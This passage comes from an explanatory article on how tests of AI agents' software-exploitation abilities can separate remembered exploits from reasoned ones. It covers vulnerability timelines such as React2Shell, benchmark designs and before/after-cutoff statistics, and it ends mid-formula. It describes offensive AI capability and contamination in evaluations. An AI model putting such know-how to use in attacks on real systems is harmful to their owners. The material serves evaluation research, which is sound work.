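# Separating exploit recall from exploit reasoning in tests of AI agents: stratified and ablation designs

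## What is the difference between recalling an exploit and working one out?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps to reach a goal. Researchers test whether these agents can exploit software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do things a program should not allow, like running commands on someone else's server. Most of these tests use publicly known flaws because testers can check the results against each flaw's known cause and fix.

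Language models learn from very large collections of text and code, much of it from the internet, including descriptions of old flaws and code that exploits them. An agent that breaks into a test system may therefore have devised an attack by studying the program, or reproduced one from its training data. Exploit reasoning means success that an agent reaches by analysing the target and the information supplied, without a remembered exploit for that vulnerability. Exploit recall means success that depends on having seen an exploit for that vulnerability, or a close account of one, in training. Whether a test measures recall or reasoning became a pressing question after Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, reported that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published vulnerabilities.

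### The public life of one vulnerability

Most publicly known flaws have an entry in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and people call both the entry and the flaw a CVE. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), each entry must describe the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. Fang and colleagues note that many disclosures give no more detail than this, so an attacker has to work out the steps.

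CVE-2025-55182, or React2Shell, shows how much can follow within days. This flaw in React, a popular library for building web applications, let an attacker with no account run commands on a vulnerable server. The dates below come from React (2025); *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* by Davidson (2025), the researcher who found the flaw; and *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* by the security firm Rapid7 (2025).

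| Date (2025) | Event | New material that could enter training data |
|---|---|---|
| Before 29 November | The flaw sits unreported in released versions of React | The vulnerable source code |
| 29 November to 2 December | Davidson reports the flaw to Meta; Meta and the React team prepare a fix in private | Nothing about the flaw |
| 3 December | React releases the fix, and the CVE entry appears | The patch, a short description, the vendor's advisory |
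| 3 to 4 December | Supposed attack code spreads | Code that does not exploit the real flaw |
| 4 December, about 30 hours after disclosure | A researcher shares a working exploit | The exploit |
| 5 December | Davidson publishes attack code; Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, gains a module; the US government lists the flaw as exploited | More versions of the exploit, ready to run |
| From 8 December | Rapid7 describes attacks on its decoy servers | Accounts of the exploit in use |

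The CVE description, as reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)* (2025), has two sentences, which name the affected packages and attribute the flaw to unsafe handling of data in web requests. React withheld further detail until users had time to update, but the patch was public, and Datadog Security Labs inferred the class of flaw from the changed code. A patch therefore adds information about the flaw to the training data beyond what the CVE entry provides.

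A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that triggers a vulnerability, often only by crashing the target, while a working exploit uses the vulnerability to cause a real breach. Security firms use these terms loosely. On 4 December, for example, Rapid7 called a working exploit a "proof-of-concept exploit". "Public exploit" can mean either kind, as long as anyone can download it, so a study that counts public exploits has to specify which kind it counts. Some of the attack code in circulation is neither. Davidson complained that bogus PoCs had ended up in publications and vulnerability databases, and Datadog noted that some of the early ones were visibly AI-generated. A model could learn these too and recall an attack that never worked.

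How much of the table a model could have seen depends on its training cutoff, the date after which its training data is said to contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff on the evening of 3 December 2025 could have seen the patch and the description of React2Shell but no working exploit, while one with a cutoff a month later could have seen everything in the table.

The dates on a CVE record can mislead a researcher about when a flaw became public. Organisations that assign CVE numbers hold pools of them in reserve, as jericho.blog's *The Rundown* (2021) explains, and the React2Shell record carries a reservation date of 8 August, almost four months before Davidson reported the flaw. A researcher who sorted flaws by reservation date would class React2Shell as older than a September cutoff, although nobody had written about it by then. Sorting by the date a CVE's entry appears can cause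 the opposite error, because outside organisations may publish advisories before then, according to NVD's *CVE FAQs*.

Contamination is the general term for the presence of test items or their solutions in training data. *SEC-bench* (2025), a set of security tasks for agents, describes the usual consequence, that scores reflect memorization instead of reasoning. Many studies can do little more than state the risk. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) warns that many of its CVEs predate the training cutoffs of the models it tested, so its success rates may be too high. Contamination shows only that recall was possible. A model may have retained nothing usable from an exploit that appeared once among billions of training documents, or it may have retained the exploit and still solved the problem by analysis.

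### How researchers test an agent

To test an agent on a flaw like React2Shell, researchers install the vulnerable version of the software in an isolated container or virtual machine, give the agent tools and a goal, and use a program to check whether it succeeded. The meaning of the score depends on how the program checks for success.

In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the agent must submit a PoC, an input that crashes the version from before the patch but not the patched one, which ties the crash to the intended flaw. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must produce a working exploit. To succeed, it has to retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than triggering it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating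 Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, tested agents on operating-system kernels, where the goal was a controlled effect that attackers can use to build a full exploit, such as writing a chosen value into kernel memory. Without a PoC to start from, their best agent caused a confirmed fault in 21 of 25 Linux tasks and reached the goal in 14.

Testers also choose how much to tell the agent. In a one-day setting, they give it a disclosed vulnerability's description, its patch or both. The name refers to flaws that are public but that some system owners have not yet patched. In a zero-day setting, the agent gets no information about the vulnerability and must find it. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes prompts for both settings in CVE-Bench, a collection of web application flaws. CyberGym has four levels. The first provides only the code, the second adds a description, the third adds a crash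 report, and the fourth adds the patch.

"Zero-day" usually means a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, but in such tests it describes only what the agent received. The flaw may have been public for years, and a model may be able to recall it.

An agent with internet access can also look the exploit up. The GPT-4 agent of Fang and colleagues had web search among its tools, so a success on a vulnerability disclosed after the training cutoff could in principle have come from a search result. If search is left on, a study of memory also partly measures search. Jang and colleagues switched web search off.

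### Degrees of recall

What a model remembers about a flaw can range from a complete attack to a general education in computer security.

The simplest case is recall of a whole exploit, and testers can stop a model from passing by reusing an old exploit unchanged. Jang and colleagues generate a new target value for each run, so an exploit that contains a value from an earlier run fails. All six old exploits that they replayed failed. However, a model that remembered the method would only have to insert the new value, and they acknowledge that their check cannot rule out memory of the vulnerability, a write-up or the exploit. *AgentXploit* (2026) makes a more modest claim for a similar check, which is that reciting a CVE description is not enough to pass because the attack has to run in the specific test environment.

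A model may instead remember only the location and cause of the flaw, for example that a certain function fails to check the length of its input. This memory adds little in a one-day setting, where the agent's instructions already give it much the same information, but in a zero-day setting it can replace the entire search for the flaw.

Memory of the codebase is even vaguer. A model trained on the source code of a popular video library knows how its files fit together, whether or not it read about a particular bug. Old code also contains other published flaws that a model may remember. In ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, captured the secret string 226 times but used the intended vulnerability in only 157 of those cases. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and mostly found agents discovering a more useful flaw near the intended one, but they say agents may also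 already know of vulnerabilities in older versions.

Finally, a model can recall general techniques, as any trained expert does. In one ExploitGym case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received a five-line input that triggered a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The flaw was reported in October 2025, after the model's cutoff. On the release version of the engine, the input produced only a harmless error. The model worked out the cause of the fault, turned it into a way to read memory, and used that to run its own code. This worked with several standard defences off, but the model failed when the testers turned them on. Leaking an address to locate code in memory is a standard method of browser exploitation, which the model surely learned somewhere, but it had to work out for itself how to apply the method to this flaw.

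Under the definition given at the start, exploit recall includes memory of the whole exploit or of a write-up detailed enough to follow, but not memory of the codebase or of general techniques. Memory of the flaw's location and cause falls just outside the definition, though that is open to dispute. For a simple web flaw, knowing that a certain form field passes its contents unchecked to the database practically dictates the attack. For a kernel flaw, the same sort of knowledge leaves most of the work undone, as the gap between 21 faults and 14 successes suggests. Another possible test is whether the memory would help with a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed. Knowledge of the codebase and of techniques would help with a new flaw in the same program, but knowing where last year's flaw was mostly would not. On that test, memory of location and cause belongs with exploit recall, at least in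 zero-day settings.

Automatic graders do not settle whether a model recalled an exploit or worked it out. ExploitGym uses a second AI agent as a judge, which reads the transcript and rejects successes that bypass the intended flaw or reproduce a known public exploit. The better of two judges agreed with human experts on all 58 transcripts in a validation sample, but the experts had labelled only whether the attack used the intended flaw. The validation therefore did not test whether a judge can recognise an exploit that the model wrote from memory, and a transcript may contain no sign of this.

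A model's success where humans have failed can be evidence of reasoning. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Mythos reproduced a browser flaw, CVE-2024-0519, that human researchers had failed to reproduce in over a year, according to Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of the benchmark. If nobody had published a way to trigger the flaw, there was no exploit to recall, though the model could still have read about the bug. Single cases like this show that reasoning happens, but not what share of an overall score it accounts for.

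### Why the distinction matters

Suppose two agents each exploit eight out of ten flaws from 2023, the first by remembering exploits and the second by analysis. They are equally dangerous to a company that still runs the 2023 software. For a flaw disclosed tomorrow, though, the first agent would have to wait for someone to publish an exploit, and then for a search tool or a new round of training to supply it, while the second could start from the patch within the hour. With React2Shell, the second agent could have used the 30 hours between the release of the fix and the first public exploit.

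Recall is still dangerous in itself, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from a score as if it were measurement error. Attackers routinely reuse published work. By 8 December 2025, Rapid7 was seeing attacks on its decoy servers that used the same technique as the exploit of 4 December, with a new payload that installed remote-control software. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) cites reports of botnets that did the same. An agent that can only recall exploits could also attack any system this way if its owner is slow to patch. But it adds less to an attacker's resources than an agent that can work exploits out, since the attacker could have downloaded the recalled exploit anyway.

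### Sorting items and changing inputs

Researchers have four main designs for telling recall from reasoning:

- They compare success on flaws disclosed before and after the model's training cutoff, since a model should not be able to recall what came later.
- They compare flaws that have a public exploit with flaws that have none.
- They remove or weaken the description of the flaw and measure how far success falls.
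- They test for recall directly, by asking for something the model could know only from memory; for *Sifting the Noise* (2026), researchers gave three models nothing but the names of test cases and asked which were vulnerable, and the models did no better than chance.

The comparisons by disclosure date and by public exploit are stratified comparisons, in which the researcher sorts test items into groups by a property they already have and compares success rates. The groups may also differ in other properties that affect success, called confounders. For example, flaws with public exploits may be easier to exploit, which is one reason someone wrote an exploit for them. Jang and colleagues had only three CVEs from after their models' cutoffs. These differed in platform and difficulty, so the researchers did not compute a before-and-after rate.

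Removing the description is an ablation. The researcher runs the same items again with one input missing or weakened, so the software, the flaw and its age stay fixed, and any difference beyond chance variation between runs comes from that input. A researcher can choose whether to give the agent a PoC, but can only sort flaws by whether a PoC exists online. When Jang and colleagues ran the same 45 tasks both ways across 11 combinations of agent and model, success rose from 37 of 495 attempts without a PoC to 113 of 495 with one. That result measures how much a PoC in the instructions helps, but not how much a PoC in the training data had already helped in both conditions.

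Testers can't remove a document from a finished model's training data, so ablations have to change the instructions or the target. For *AgentXploit*, researchers rewrote the vulnerable code without its original names, comments and file paths, which kept the flaw but removed cues that might help a model remember it. Removing a description is less selective because it takes away both a memory cue and information an agent would need to reason.

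## Do agents do better on vulnerabilities disclosed before their training cutoff?

Researchers establish the model's training cutoff, date each vulnerability, and sort the vulnerabilities into those from before the cutoff and those from after it. They then run the same agent on both groups under the same conditions and compare the success rates. An agent that relies on recall should do better on the earlier group, provided the two groups are otherwise equally difficult.

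The three main comparisons found no statistically significant advantage on vulnerabilities disclosed before the training cutoff. However, the agents had to trigger or repair a vulnerability, not build a working exploit.

### Dating a vulnerability

Whether a vulnerability falls before or after the cutoff depends on which event counts as its date. *SEC-bench* used the day the CVE number was reserved. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the day a developer submitted the patch. For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues used the day of disclosure.

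These rules can classify the same flaw differently, as with one of the 15 that Fang and colleagues gave to GPT-4. CVE-2023-41334 is a flaw in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, that lets an attacker run commands. Fang and colleagues list it as published on 18 March 2024, more than four months after the cutoff they give for GPT-4, 6 November 2023, so by publication date it falls after the cutoff. By reservation date it could fall on either side, because its CVE number gives only the year. By patch date, the answer depends on when Astropy's developers made their fix public, which Fang and colleagues do not report. If they did so before the cutoff, the model could have learned from the changed code.

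GPT-4 exploited the Astropy flaw, so moving it to the earlier group would change the study's result after the cutoff from 9 of 11 to 8 of 10. The success rate would barely change, from 82% to 80%, but the later group was already small. Another flaw in that group, found in the monitoring tool Hertzbeat, also has a 2023 CVE number and a 2024 publication date.

A badly chosen date can put an exploit that the model never saw in the earlier group, or put material that it did see in the later group. Both errors make the groups more alike, so both shrink any difference that recall produces. Each of the dating rules allows both errors:

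| Date used | How an unseen exploit gets into the earlier group | How published material gets into the later group |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation of the CVE number | An organisation reserves the number months before anyone publishes the flaw, as with React2Shell | Someone posts a public bug report before anyone reserves a number |
| Submission of the patch | Developers patch the flaw before the cutoff, but the exploit appears after it | Someone reports the bug in public before developers fix it |
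| Disclosure | The disclosure comes before the cutoff, but nobody publishes an exploit until later | Developers publish the patch before the disclosure |

Some CVE numbers in SEC-bench may have been reserved late, because the benchmark draws on flaws with bug reports in public trackers such as GitHub Issues. Such a report may predate the CVE number and may include a PoC.

Late exploits are a problem for Pu and colleagues because they took their flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for exploiting the Linux kernel and makes exploits public only after a grace period for fixing. A flaw patched a week before the cutoff counts as an earlier one, even though its exploit would have come out too late for the training data. A researcher could reduce both kinds of error by recording the dates of each flaw's first public trace and first public exploit, and leaving out any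 flaw for which the cutoff falls between them.

### Establishing the cutoff

Developers state their models' training cutoffs with varying precision. Jang and colleagues found an exact day for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (31 August 2025), only a month for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (May 2025), and no official date for Kimi K2.5, so they could not sort any vulnerabilities for that model. They counted a CVE published on the cutoff day as disclosed before the cutoff. Where they had only a month, they left that month's CVEs out of both the before and after groups.

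Other researchers have had to guess their models' training cutoffs. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) uses plugin flaws disclosed between 15 September and 27 October 2025. It assumes that the models' cutoffs fell in the first half of that year, which could not be confirmed, and acknowledges that a model might have learned about some flaws through later updates. It cites as evidence against leakage that no model found a flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin that had been public since 15 September. This is weak evidence, because a model can recall some flaws and not others.

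*Ulysses* (2026) introduces a set of 25 web application flaws from 2025 and 2026, but it contradicts itself about the training cutoffs of the models tested. It states in one place that all the CVEs came out after the cutoffs, and in another that the researchers chose models whose cutoffs fell after the disclosures. The second statement may be a slip, but the two have opposite implications for recall, and only a list of the dates would show which is correct.

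Agents may also look up information online, so *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of agents on mobile apps, used public disclosure as the dividing line rather than the training cutoff alone. The team also searched transcripts for signs of lookups, though they had transcripts for only 114 of the 124 runs in which an agent triggered a flaw. They found no successful lookups of public source code among the runs in which agents received only the packaged app and had restricted network access. Pu and colleagues avoided the problem by blocking internet access.

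### What the comparisons found

The largest comparison comes from CyberGym, which contains 1,507 flaws disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. Wang and colleagues tested 11 models and compared results on flaws disclosed before and after the training cutoff for four that had more than 50 flaws after their cutoffs. The comparison uses the main task, which gives the agent the code and a short description.

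Pu and colleagues ran a smaller test on harder software. Their system, K-REPRO, gives the agent a Linux kernel patch, and the agent must write a program that crashes the kernel version from just before the patch. They tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max at a very high reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium one on 100 flaws. Both OpenAI models have a training cutoff of 30 September 2024.

The table gives the results of both studies. The fourth column shows how many later flaws each model would have triggered if it had succeeded on them at the same rate as on earlier ones.

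| Benchmark and model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Expected after the cutoff at the earlier rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 10.5 | 0.87 |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 13.8 | 0.13 |
| CyberGym, GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 8.8 | 0.86 |
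| CyberGym, o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| K-REPRO, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 24.6 | 0.55 |
| K-REPRO, GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 20.3 | 0.84 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions when some counts are small. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the cutoff had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and none of these is close to that threshold. This does not show that the true difference is zero, because with so few successes in the later groups, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

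On CyberGym, three of the four models did slightly better on flaws disclosed after their training cutoff. GPT-4.1 was the exception. It triggered 8 of these later flaws, compared with about 14 expected from its rate on earlier ones. If the later flaws were harder, o4-mini should have done worse on them too, because its flaws are split into the same earlier and later groups, but its rate rose slightly. However, o4-mini is a poor check because it had only four later successes. Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which kept its score low on both groups.

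The four results are also not fully independent, because all the splits divide the same 1,507 flaws by date. The 88 flaws disclosed after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training cutoff are among the 113 for GPT-5 and the 142 for the other two models. An unusually easy batch of flaws in early 2025 would have raised all four post-cutoff success rates and could have hidden an effect of recall.

Wang and colleagues checked for differences in difficulty by comparing the lengths of the known PoCs, and found similar distributions before and after each cutoff. Length is a reasonable measure because agents did best on flaws that a PoC of under ten bytes can trigger, and succeeded only about 10% of the time when the PoC was longer than 100 bytes. But the flaws up to July 2024 come from an existing collection called ARVO, while Wang and colleagues gathered the 139 more recent ones themselves. Nearly every flaw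 in the later groups was therefore collected differently from the earlier ones, although all of them originate in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service for open-source software.

The researchers also argue that the low success rates are evidence against contamination. The rates do limit how much recall could have contributed, since GPT-4.1 cannot have reproduced a remembered PoC for more than 9.7% of the earlier flaws. But recall could in principle still account for many of its 133 successes.

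**K-REPRO.** Both models did slightly worse on later flaws, as would be expected if they relied partly on recall. KernelCTF has published write-ups and exploit code for many of its flaws, so the models could have learned complete attacks on some of the earlier ones. If recall were the main source of their success, the drop on later flaws should have been larger.

Pu and colleagues checked more closely than Wang and colleagues whether their groups were comparable. Race conditions, flaws that appear only when operations overlap in a particular way, were much harder to trigger than other flaws. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 7 of 24 race conditions and 49 of 76 other flaws. Race conditions made up nearly the same share of both groups, 24.1% of the earlier one and 23.8% of the later one, so their distribution is unlikely to have created or hidden a difference between the groups.

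Agents also did better on out-of-bounds errors, where the kernel reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, than on errors where it uses or frees memory it has already released. This held after the researchers adjusted for race conditions. Out-of-bounds errors made up 15.5% of the earlier group and 17.5% of the later one.

The balance check did not cover the messages developers attach to their patches, which also seemed to matter. GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded on 6 of 13 flaws when the message did not mention a bug that anyone could trigger, and on 6 of 8 when it described how to trigger one. If developers wrote more revealing messages in one period than in the other, the comparison would be slightly skewed.

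Chance alone can produce most of a gap as large as GPT-5.1 Codex Max's six points. When Pu and colleagues repeated the test on all 100 flaws with nothing changed, the success rate fell from 56% to 52%, and 18 flaws had a different outcome.

An agent that remembers a PoC might write it correctly at the first attempt, while one that is working it out would usually need several. The study also allows a small test of this idea. GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded with its first PoC on six flaws, three of them disclosed after the cutoff. GPT-5.1 Codex did so on ten, of which three were disclosed after the cutoff. Flaws disclosed after the cutoff made up about 40% of each model's total successes, so first-attempt successes were not clearly concentrated among the flaws that the models could have remembered.

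**SEC-bench.** The third comparison is much smaller. Researchers picked 15 flaws at random from each side of the cutoff and gave them to GPT-4o (cutoff September 2023) and Claude 3 Haiku (August 2023). One task was to produce a PoC from a description and a crash report, and the other was to write a patch.

| Task and model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| PoC, GPT-4o | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0 of 15 |
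| PoC, Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Patch, GPT-4o | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
| Patch, Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |

The researchers concluded from a paired test (p = 0.27) that the groups did not differ significantly. For PoCs, that conclusion rests on a single success in 60 attempts, which is too few to tell recall from reasoning. The patching results are more informative, but they concern memory of fixes. One model's patching total rose by one flaw, and the other's fell by one.

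### How equal success rates can mislead

If recall plays no part, agents should succeed at similar rates on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after the cutoff. The rates could also be similar if recall helped with the earlier vulnerabilities but those happened to be harder.

*JavaVulBench* (2026) shows that vulnerabilities published before and after a model's training cutoff can differ enough in difficulty to matter. The benchmark tests whether models can recognise vulnerable Java code, not whether they can attack it. The researchers split the test items by CVE publication date at each model's cutoff, and for the most capable models up to 59% of the items fell before it. On a sample of 200 items, the four strongest models tested through commercial interfaces all had higher F1 scores when the researchers removed the pre-cutoff items. F1 combines the share of flaws that a model catches with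 the share of its alarms that are correct.

Recall would produce the opposite pattern, and the researchers suggest that the earlier items were harder. If so, recall might still have raised the earlier scores, but the comparison can't show by how much. A difference in difficulty could also hide the effect of recall in CyberGym and K-REPRO, though their checks on PoC length, race conditions and flaw types make a large difference less likely.

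K-REPRO and CyberGym's main task are also one-day settings, where remembering a flaw's location adds little. These comparisons can mainly detect memory of the PoC itself, or of an account detailed enough to rebuild it.

CyberGym reports one result from a zero-day setting, where memory of a flaw's location should matter more. Given only the source code, GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of all cases and in five of the 142 cases from after its cutoff, which is also 3.5%. There is therefore no sign that memory guided the model to earlier flaws, but a couple more or fewer successes among the later ones would change that comparison.

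There is even less evidence on working exploits. Fang and colleagues asked for real attacks but had only 15 vulnerabilities, and Jang and colleagues had too few vulnerabilities disclosed after the cutoff to make a comparison. In their main results for ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues break down success by type of software, not by date. They address contamination by arguing that complete solutions to most of their tasks are not widely available. The results for CyberGym and K-REPRO may not apply to exploitation, where a remembered exploit could supply all the steps between a crash and control of a system.

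### Why the later group runs out

As new models are released with later training cutoffs, a fixed benchmark eventually has no vulnerabilities disclosed after the cutoff, and researchers can no longer compare the two groups. CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from 21 April 2025, so any model with a later cutoff could have seen every vulnerability in the set.

Wang and colleagues already faced this constraint when they ran their comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate of the 11 models in the standard test, at 17.9%, but it was not among the four models for which they had more than 50 flaws disclosed after the training cutoff. The SEC-bench team had the same problem. Their main results are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku for the cutoff comparison because those models' early cutoffs left more flaws to choose from. Older models are easier to test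 for recall in this way, but their results are less informative about the models in use.

Jang and colleagues collected models' training cutoffs and built a benchmark of 40 CVEs in the Linux and Windows kernels. The last column of the table applies the same cutoffs to CyberGym.

| Model | Training cutoff | Kernel CVEs after the cutoff (of 40) | Period still covered by CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
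| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 August 2025 | 1 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 1 | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 3 | March to 21 April 2025 |
| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | 3 | February to 21 April 2025 |

CyberGym's 139 most recent flaws cover almost nine months, or about 16 a month. At that rate, neither Haiku 4.5 nor Gemma 4 would have 50 flaws disclosed after its training cutoff, the number Wang and colleagues required. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, report CyberGym scores for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but nobody can separate those scores by whether the flaws were disclosed before or after the cutoff.

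K-REPRO's set is newer, with KernelCTF cases released up to 24 November 2025, but it would not stay useful for much longer. It has 42 flaws from after the September 2024 cutoff, or about three a month, so fewer than ten would fall after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

Pooling results across models would not have solved the problem for Jang and colleagues. Each of their test conditions included 16 cases in which an agent tried to exploit a vulnerability disclosed after its model's training cutoff, but a pooled rate would have counted the same three CVEs repeatedly. Thirteen of the 16 cases were Windows tasks that required writing to a chosen address in kernel memory.

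Adding new flaws can restore the later group for a while, but this takes continual work, and the additions can never be completely recent. For safety, Wang and colleagues included only flaws that developers had patched at least three months earlier. A new batch may also differ from the old one in the software it covers or in how researchers found the flaws, which could again make the groups unequal in difficulty.

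### Testing only on new flaws

Some researchers test only on material from after the cutoff. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, tests two models on 28 challenges from 11 capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable programs to retrieve a secret string. The competitions took place between September 2025 and March 2026, after both models' cutoffs. With up to three attempts at each challenge, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 11 (39%) and GPT-5.3 solved 16 (57%).

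These are working exploits, which the researchers checked with randomly generated strings. The models are also much more recent than those in the three main comparisons. Solutions to some of the challenges were online by the time of the test, but the researchers discarded any run in which an agent had consulted one. The remaining runs are good evidence that the agents can exploit programs without remembering a solution, although competition challenges are smaller than most real software.

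The transcripts also show that the agents had little trouble finding unfamiliar flaws in small programs, but much more trouble building the attack. Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 27 challenges but leaked a memory address in only 15, and GPT-5.3 found it in 26 but leaked an address in only 18. Modern systems place code at random addresses, so an attacker usually needs such a leak before going further.

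The study has no comparison group of older challenges, so it cannot show whether the same agents would have done better on them. If Opus 4.6 had solved 60% of equally hard challenges from 2023, that would suggest that recall contributes a good deal to its scores on older benchmarks, while a rate near 39% would suggest that it does not.

Scores from another study can't substitute, because success depends heavily on test conditions. When Fujiwara and colleagues raised the time limit from one hour to two, the totals rose from 11 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and from 16 to 23 for GPT-5.3. Those increases are larger than any gap between earlier and later flaws in CyberGym or K-REPRO.

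The same limitation affects a check in *Sifting the Noise*, a study of whether agents can weed out false alarms from tools that scan code for flaws. The researchers gathered flaws from five open-source projects, with both the vulnerable code and the fix dating from 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. The agent reached an F1 score of 95.5%, which they took as a sign that its results generalise beyond the public benchmark they had used earlier. But the benchmark was in Java and the new projects were in C and C++, so the two sets differ in language as well as age. The high score shows that the agent can do the task without having seen the answers, but it doesn't show whether memory had helped on the Java benchmark.

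Sets of new flaws also tend to be small and uneven, since researchers have to take whatever has come out recently. *Revelio* (2026), which presents a system for finding memory errors, uses a set of ten CVEs from 2026. The researchers removed existing attack inputs and other helpful files from the test environments so that an agent could not find the answer there. Four of the ten flaws are in the same two source files, and three more are in the network analysis program Wireshark. An agent that handles those two projects well would get a high score, whatever its ability on other software.

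Testing an agent on flaws disclosed after its training cutoff is still the more direct way to measure how it would handle a future flaw, and it requires no comparison group of older flaws. The older group is necessary for judging how far to trust a score on a benchmark like CyberGym, where a recent model could have seen every flaw in training.

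## How much recall could those comparisons have missed?

The cutoff comparisons could have missed a large effect of recall. For some models, the data are consistent with recall accounting for half or more of the successes on flaws that predate the cutoff.

### How Fisher's exact test works

GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of K-REPRO's 100 kernel flaws, including 22 of the 42 in the later group. If the training cutoff made no difference, the 56 would be spread at random between the earlier and later groups, and the later group would have 23 or 24 of them on average. The p-value from Fisher's exact test is the proportion of all possible ways of choosing 42 flaws for the later group that give a split at least as lopsided as the real one, which here is 55%.

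With 56 successes in total, a drop in performance on later flaws would have been significant only if 18 or fewer of those successes had come from the later group. At 18, the success rate would have been 66% before the cutoff and 43% after it, a gap of 23 percentage points. Any smaller drop would have counted as "no significant difference", even if recall had caused it.

For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues also ran a two-proportion z-test, an approximation that suits large samples. Its p-values ranged from 0.11 for GPT-4.1 to 0.93 for GPT-5, so the choice of test did not affect their conclusion.

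### How large an effect fits the data

A 95% confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of plausible values for the true gap. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

In the usual formula, each group adds p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the gap, where p is the group's success rate and n is its number of flaws. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, this is 0.0042 for the 58 earlier flaws and 0.0059 for the 42 later ones. The square root of their sum is 0.101, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 19.7 points on either side of the observed gap of 6.2 points. The interval therefore runs from about −13 to +26 points, where a positive number means the agent did better on earlier flaws. At the upper end, recall would account for 26 of the 58.6 points in the earlier success rate,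 or nearly half. The interval for GPT-5.1 Codex is similar, from −17 to +23.

The same formula gives an interval of 0 to 8.2 points for GPT-4.1's gap of 4.1 points, which would make the gap borderline significant. The formula is unreliable here because GPT-4.1 had only eight successes in the later group. Newcombe's method, which works better with small counts, gives −1.2 to +7.3 points. This interval includes zero, consistent with Fisher's test (p = 0.13).

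These intervals look narrow only because the success rates are low. The table gives intervals calculated with Newcombe's method for all four CyberGym models, and its last column compares the upper end of each interval with the model's success rate on earlier flaws.

| Model | Gap in points (before minus after) | 95% interval | Upper end as a share of the earlier success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.6 | −9.2 to +5.1 | 43% |
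| GPT-4.1 | +4.1 | −1.2 to +7.3 | 75% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | −0.2 | −6.8 to +3.8 | 49% |
| o4-mini | −0.4 | −4.7 to +1.6 | 65% |

The upper ends are not the likeliest values, but the data can't exclude the possibility that recall produced three-quarters of GPT-4.1's earlier successes.

SEC-bench's comparison has almost no power to detect recall. Each group has only 15 flaws, so one flaw changes the success rate by 6.7 points, and an agent that triggers none of them could still have a true success rate as high as 22%. Even if an agent triggered none of the later flaws, it would have had to trigger at least five of the 15 earlier ones (33%) for the difference to be significant on Fisher's test. The best agent triggered only 18% of the full set of 200 flaws, so the comparison would probably have missed recall even in a model whose every success came from memory. Results also vary considerably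 by chance between runs. When the SEC-bench researchers ran one agent five times, its success rate averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which is larger than the effect of one flaw.

### How many flaws would be enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of flaws needed in each group is approximately:

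7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

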